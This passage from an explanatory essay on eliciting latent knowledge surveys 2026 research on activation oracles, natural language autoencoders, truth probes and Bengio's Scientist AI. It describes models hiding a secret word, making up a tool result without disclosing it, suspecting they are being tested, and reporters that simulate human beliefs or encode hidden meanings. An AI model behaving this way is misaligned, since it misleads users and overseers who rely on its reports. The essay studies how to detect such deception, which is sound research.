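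Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train this habit away. They had another model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might well be answerable from the target's activations on that part. Reconstructing the text therefore does little to help an oracle during training. The new questions raised the oracle's score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

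The training answers came from what the target later wrote, so nobody had to know the truth about anything else. The owner of a predictor could write similar questions about it and take the answers from its later forecasts. But those answers would describe future footage, which in the undetectable theft still shows a diamond after the real one is gone.

The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word test, this raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Requiring agreement protects well against random invention but not against a simulator, which would answer "Yes" all ten times.

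Oracles can also fail to report information that is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles built on models that were already hiding a word. These oracles rarely recovered the word that their own base model was hiding, perhaps because they inherited its tendency not to say it. In the original ELK design, the reporter shares a network with the predictor, so it could inherit tendencies in the same way.

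### Descriptions trained without labels

A *natural language autoencoder* is trained mostly without a labeller. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One describes an activation in English, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

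One of the ideas from the 2022 ELK prize also rewarded a reporter for helping another AI reconstruct the predictor's state. The objection was that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

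They also tested whether descriptions captured something the target used. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the description of one activation did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than after a similar random change. This is good evidence that the description identified a state that affected the model's behaviour. However, anyone who read the system prompt could have written the description, so the result doesn't show that the method can find anything beyond what is in the text.

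Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that high reconstruction scores don't make the descriptions true. Suppose every description swaps the words "safe" and "stolen", and the rebuilding model swaps them back. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but the owner reads that a stolen diamond is safe. The words keep their English meanings only because the describing model first learns from Claude's summaries of text and some restraint limits how far later training can move it from that start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

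Denamganaï then measured how much a reader learns from the descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each conversation had one true account and several false ones that differed from it in a claim or two, and a language model judge ranked them. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the judge's result with the evidence shuffled and 100% was a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation, but 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the autoencoder's description. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. They conveyed the topic but lost the details, and whether the diamond is safe or gone is the kind of detail its owner needs.

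All of those accounts concerned things written in the conversation, as in cases 1 to 3. Another test was about whether a hint in the prompt had caused the target's answer to a multiple-choice question. The conversation doesn't show whether it had, but Denamganaï could find out by running the target again without the hint. A linear probe detected the hint's effect from the activations. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge reading them learned little about its effect. An activation oracle also conveyed little of what the probe had detected.

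In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. Longer training and better designs did not make the descriptions any better at revealing whether the mark had misled the model. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little of this information. The probe's success in the other two models makes that explanation less likely in general, but it could still be true of Qwen3-8B.

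Their other results are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B is poor at saying how old a blogger is, when someone wrote a piece of prose, or what a writer's native language is. With nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the descriptions brought out information the model had but didn't use when asked. Another model could get more of this information from the text alone, since the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate that way.

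In their test closest to case 4, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical jobs, such as looking up a record, with a broken tool. They kept the cases where Qwen made up a result and didn't say so. Someone reading the reply would believe the record was real, but some descriptions of the activations contained phrases like "mock license records", contradicting what the user saw, as a direct translator would. Scores on this test varied too much between training runs for them to use it to compare autoencoders, so it shows that such reports happen but not how reliable they are.

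More training does not reliably improve the descriptions. Every score rose over the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction had improved further, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing a text's historical period and the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) likewise found that training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

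### Probes for truth

Older experiments used much simpler reporters. A *truth probe* scores a statement as true or false from a model's activations. In 2022 Burns and colleagues found a way to train one without labels. Their method gives a statement probability p and its negation probability q, and adjusts the probe to minimise

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Truth fits this pattern because exactly one of the two statements is true. But a viewer's opinions can be just as consistent, so a probe that tracked them would also score perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues later found that such probes can pick up the opinion of a simulated speaker instead of the truth.

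A probe trained on labels has the same difficulty, because it is itself a reporter trained on human answers. Probes do very well on statements whose truth people know, which belong in cases 1 to 3. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen3-32B and tested it unchanged in 15 models on 200 new statements. It scored from 0.94 to 1.00 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that a probe can be nearly perfect on familiar material and worse than chance elsewhere. A large model's activations have more dimensions than a typical training set has examples, so many different probes fit the examples equally well.

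In role-play, a speaker's opinion can differ from the truth. When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, their probe still scored the figures' mistakes well below true statements. Role-play lowered the scores of false claims, but by less when the character would have believed the claim than when the character would have rejected it. This happened for all 15 characters, whether the researchers used a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared truth probes in eight models playing liberals and conservatives. Some of the probability assigned to controversial statements shifted with the role, and all but one of the statistically significant shifts were in the expected direction.

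A more thorough method of training a character, which includes having the model write about itself in that role, raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by 0.124 on the scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The model also defended those beliefs 62% of the time, far more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. So if a reporter shares its network with the predictor, training it to answer as people would might also alter the predictor's states and leave less for a probe to find.

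Mallen and Belrose deliberately created a version of case 4 by fine-tuning models to make systematic mistakes when a certain cue appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. When the cue is present, the output is wrong, but the experimenters know the right answer and can use a probe to look for it in the activations. Researchers still test new methods on these models, as in *MechELK* (2026). If the probe is correct, the truth is decodable even when the model outputs something else. However, this training is unusually likely to preserve the truth in the activations, because the model must still give the right answer on prompts without the cue.

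### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* tests what happens when the labels themselves are wrong. In 2023 a team that again included Collin Burns trained a strong model on the answers of a weak one, in place of a person, and scored it against the correct answers. They measured how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

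If a weak teacher scores 60%, a stronger student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap after learning only from a GPT-2-level model.

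Training a student model on a weaker teacher's labels is like training a reporter on videos that include undetectable thefts, with the viewers' mistaken labels. The student is sometimes right where its teacher would be wrong, which is hopeful. Burns's team also found that students did better if they first had some unlabelled training on related material. This fits the idea that a model falls back on concepts it already has when the labels are imperfect. But the experiment measures only accuracy, and a student can beat a weak teacher without translating anything, for example by simulating a better-informed person.

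Later explanations mostly address why the student doesn't learn all of its teacher's mistakes. The proposed reasons include the student's greater capacity, a different penalty on complexity, and stopping its training early. In the mathematical model of *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), stopping at the right moment lets the student learn the main pattern in the labels before it copies too many errors.

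That should work best for errors that are hard to learn. The mistakes people make about a fake screen are easy to learn for anything that models people, and language models are trained on a lot of human opinion but very few of GPT-2's mistakes. So the experiments may make copying look harder than it would be with a human teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. But a simulator would be very confident about an undetectable theft, because the footage looks perfect.

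### When nobody knows the answer

In each of these experiments, the researchers could check the reporter's answers because they chose the secret word, broke the tool, or had a record of the blogger's age. The vault's owner worries about thefts for which there is no such record.

A reporter's failure on a staged test is easier to interpret than its success. If the predictor clearly represents the trick and the reporter still says "Yes", the reporter isn't translating in that case. But the experimenter also knows about the trick, so a reporter that simulates the experimenter, or anyone as well informed, gives the same correct answers as a translator. If a reporter catches all 300 of 300 staged tricks, the owner can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of tricks of that kind, but that confidence doesn't extend to tricks no person has thought of. Friedl and colleagues make the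 corresponding point about training, since adding the staged cases to the training set still leaves the first undetected theft outside it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same limit when they used descriptions to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They acknowledge that a model's true belief is unobservable, so they changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. As expected, the descriptions mentioned testing more often for actual tests than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A describer that only reconstructed the text would show both effects, because a reader would also find the artificial tests more suspicious. The descriptions also changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's activations directly, which is better evidence that the descriptions depended on the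 model's state.

Questions about a model's own processing are a partial exception to the limit. The experimenters could test whether a hint had caused an answer by removing the hint and running the model again, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The owner could check some of a reporter's claims about the predictor in the same way, such as a claim that the forecast depends on a screen in front of the camera. But running the predictor again would show only what its forecast depends on, not whether the diamond is behind the screen.

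## Would separating facts from claims in the training data make the answers about the world?

Most of the models in these experiments first learned from ordinary text, in which a proven theorem and a mistaken blog post look much alike. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to label facts and claims differently before training starts. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a system he calls *Scientist AI*, which estimates how probable statements are without trying to cause any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in mathematical detail.

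The Scientist AI proposal raises both the text-or-world question and the question about reporters. A Scientist AI would learn mostly from text, as a language model does, but its answers should be about the world. The same network would be both predictor and reporter, since it would predict the records in its training data and answer questions that those records don't settle. The design therefore has to produce states that are about the world and give people a way to ask about them.

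### Facts, claims and hypotheses

The first step is to sort the training data into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a person or organisation said something, along with the source, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The record would state only that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

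Factual form can also express hypotheses. "The Earth is flat" can be a hidden variable, a statement whose truth isn't established in the data. Whenever the data contain a claim that X, the system must include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain why someone made the claim. It can add others, such as the speaker's motives. A component called the *Explainer* proposes these hidden variables, and the predictor estimates the probability that each is true.

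This requirement matters because on most topics, such as politics or psychology, the data consist almost entirely of claims. Without it, factual form would appear only in mathematics, computing and measurements. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether the training could do without verified facts altogether. Bengio said it couldn't, because the system needs them less for their content than for learning how to express a property of the world, as opposed to what somebody said about it.

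### From a guard's log to a query

Suppose a night guard at the SmartVault writes in the log, "The diamond is in the room." The sorting step turns this into "The night guard wrote in the vault log on 3 May at 9 p.m.: 'The diamond is in the room.'" To explain the record, the Explainer must propose the hidden statement "The diamond was in the room on 3 May at 9 p.m." It might also propose "Someone had put a fake screen in front of the camera."

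Suppose the other records, including the vault's own actions that evening, leave a 30% chance that the diamond was there and a 70% chance that someone had stolen it behind a perfect screen. The guard would write the same sentence 99% of the time in either case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the diamond was there, given what the guard wrote, is

(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.3.

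The guard's sentence makes no difference because the guard would probably have written it anyway. If the only possible theft were an open one, and the guard wrote the sentence after 1% of such thefts, the same calculation would give about 98%.

The owner can now ask how likely the guard was to write that the diamond was in the room, and the system should answer 99%, which is roughly what a human simulator reports. The owner can also ask, in factual form, whether the diamond was in the room, and the system should answer 30%, as a direct translator would. Bengio complains that users can ask ordinary language models only the first kind of question.

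### The training target

The answer the system should give is a *Bayesian posterior*. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions, and updates it on the training data. For a statement y in a context x, with training data D, the target is

P(y | x, D).

Training minimises a measure of the gap between the network's estimates and this posterior. The measure must be one that is zero only when the two agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it follows the posterior without any aim of its own. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are sparse or misleading.

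Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly because it covers too many possible statements. The network approximates it, averaging over a few relevant hidden statements that the Explainer selects.

A second condition is that training must never reward the network for the effects of its answers. For example, a forecast might persuade engineers to give the system more computing power, which would make its later forecasts more accurate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this condition central to the safety case. But the condition addresses hidden goals, which a human simulator needn't have. Preventing simulation depends much more on separating facts from claims.

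### A limited promise

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes treating the system as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He doesn't claim to have solved ELK. The system may know things that it doesn't reveal, but people can trust it when it confidently calls something true or false. That could be enough for the vault's owner, who can reject any plan for which the answer is "unknown".

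The exact version of the promise uses a tolerance, ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the system fails when it gives a statement a probability above 95% but the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% but the posterior is above 10%. The promise is that, with enough computation, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask it. A confident answer could still be false, because failure is defined relative to the posterior, not the facts.

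Many safety questions, such as whether a plan will lose the diamond tomorrow, can't be answered with certainty today. Bengio suggests asking instead whether the posterior probability of losing the diamond lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so this question has a definite answer, even if finding it takes a lot of computation.

The promise doesn't cover conclusions that the network reaches but never expresses. Bengio and colleagues accept that its inner layers might contain such conclusions, and their definition of caution allows this. Friedl and colleagues go further and require an honest agent to give its best guess.

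### What is proved and what is assumed

The proof of the promise is short because it relies heavily on an assumption. With ρ at 0.1, the network's estimate differs from the posterior by more than five percentage points in every failure. Bengio and colleagues assume that differences of any fixed size become rare as training continues, so failures must become rare too.

Their main theorem is about dangerous predictors. It supposes that a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the risk of some specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit. At every step of training,

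probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To find R, we group untrained predictors by their loss and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The inequality is proved, but the claim that C × R is small depends on informal arguments and further assumptions.

One argument is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each user. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

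A human simulator's errors are not independent. A network that misreads "the diamond is in the room" in one simple way will be wrong about every undetectable theft. Bengio and colleagues consider systematic misreadings and expect dangerous ones to be rare, partly because a misread statement would tend to contradict its paraphrases and implications. But their theorem also uses the posterior to measure danger, so if the posterior contained the same misreading of the harm, the predictor could count as safe under the theorem.

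Two assumptions about meaning are therefore crucial. The first is that the best explanations of the data rely heavily on facts, not just on other claims. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people say in many contexts. The second is that, with enough data and computation, the network won't confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning unless the data justify it. If a question remains ambiguous, the network's probability should reflect that.

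Bengio and colleagues present both as premises that need testing. They specify what the sorting step must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

### What else could "X is true" mean?

Separating facts from claims in the training data teaches the network that "X is true" differs from "Anna said X". But the network might still treat "X is true" as equivalent to "careful people would accept X", rather than as a statement about X itself.

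That reading fits every factual record, or nearly every one, because the designers present a statement as fact only if careful people already accept it. Those people have checked the proofs and trust the instruments. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is neither a single measurement nor a proof, so somebody has to judge that it is well enough established. The factual records are therefore like cases 1 to 3 in the vault.

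The two readings would do equally well if the careful people had all the data and reasoned perfectly, because they would then reach the posterior themselves. In the dangerous reading, the people have ordinary human limits, and an undetectable theft would fool them.

Bengio and colleagues say that the wider pattern of evidence, not wording alone, has to anchor a statement's meaning. The same words appear in hypotheses, claims, translations, contradictions and measurements. A network that gave them a different hidden meaning would need a longer description of the world, and the prior penalises length. This is a good argument against eccentric meanings, such as "diamond" meaning "egg" in a single context. It is weaker against reading X as "careful people would accept X", because that is one general rule covering every statement. The network also already needs a model of what people accept to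 explain what they say.

Measurements provide a better defence because the light that reaches a photodetector is affected by the diamond but not by people's opinions of it. If "The diamond is in the room" has to help explain the detector's readings as well as the guard's log, it should behave like a statement about the diamond.

This defence is weaker where the records are mostly claims. If most writers think Reno is east of Los Angeles, their shared belief explains what they write more directly than Reno's location does. A good causal model would include both the location and the belief, and "Reno is east of Los Angeles" could be linked to either. Geographic survey data would help link it to the location, but no comparable data exists for people's private intentions.

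When a listener asked Bengio after his talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but he can't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings match what a normal language model would say. Such a test could reveal that "diamond" had come to mean something bizarre, but it would be much less useful for detecting a drift towards what people would accept, because a normal language model learned from what people wrote.

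Bengio and colleagues propose other tests, such as rewording or translating a question, checking for contradictions, and comparing factual questions with questions about claims. A system that only reported the opinions of careful people would probably pass all of these. A harder test would use evidence that people had undervalued. Researchers could train a system only on records from before 1950, when most geologists still rejected the idea that continents move. They could then ask it for the probability that continents move and the probability that a careful geologist would accept that they do. A much higher answer to the first question would suggest that the system's answers to factual questions don't just report what such geologists would accept.

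In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the related doubt that a system that had learned factual form from mathematics and science might extend it well to psychology, or might fail to extend it at all. Bengio replied that it would fail by being unsure, which is what we want from a safety system. That seems right if the system only lacks information, but a system that had learned the wrong meaning for factual form could be as confident as the people whose acceptance it was predicting.

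*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the plan, argues that such a system would be hard to train without human data, but that using this data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Recording claims as claims partly answers this objection, because a network can predict what the guard will write without answering the owner in the guard's voice. The post also doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The 2026 design avoids constructing a new language by using English for its hidden variables, but the network's use of English still has to map onto reality.

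One reader of the post suggested that an AI should usually describe causes the way people describe similar causes. This rule is sensible wherever people understand the causes, but people watching an undetectable theft don't understand them.

### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Friedl and colleagues extend their results to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing a 2025 account of the design. Francis Rhys Ward, one of Friedl's coauthors, is also an author of the 2026 paper. The two papers might seem to conflict, because Friedl and colleagues say that training can't guarantee honesty and the 2026 paper offers a route to it.

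The theorems do not contradict each other. The impossibility theorem covers training strategies that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that only the posterior minimises, on every question the system can answer, including those that nobody can label. A training method that met this requirement and reached the minimum would distinguish between a translator and a simulator.

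A real method may not be able to meet the requirement, because it would have to calculate its loss from the available records, and none of them shows that an undetectable theft took place. If two readings of factual form fit all the records equally well and are equally simple, nothing in training would favor the one about the world. The problem would then be much the same as in the impossibility theorem, except that the people who decide which records count as facts would replace the evaluator who grades answers.

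Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his design, Scientist AI, avoids part of the ELK problem because its hidden variables have English names. In the original problem the variables are anonymous, so nobody knows where in the network to look for the system's beliefs. Names make it easier to ask a question, but the impossibility theorem holds even when every question refers to the right variable. Scientist AI needs the names to have their intended meanings and the training to favour answers that follow the evidence over answers that people would accept.

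Nor do Bengio and colleagues promise the certainty that the theorem rules out. They describe ELK as only partly mitigated.

### The first experiments

In April 2026 a prototype was still at the planning stage. Bengio described two experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train a small model, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on the sorted data from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same material. The other would fine-tune an existing model and track whether it became less deceptive without becoming less capable. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

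Bengio's team had already had trouble measuring capability. Even a little fine-tuning on any data lowered most open models' scores on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspects that the models had been overfitted to those benchmarks. If so, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a less capable model.

The July paper does not test the design experimentally. LawZero presents the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Bengio hopes that a successful prototype would persuade companies or governments to spend the billions a full-scale version would need. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would work as well in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

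The planned comparisons should show whether sorting the data makes a model less deceptive. They might not show whether its factual answers are about the world, because a human simulator can be wrong about the diamond without deceiving anyone on purpose. To test that, the researchers would need questions where the answer supported by the training data differs from the one careful people would give.
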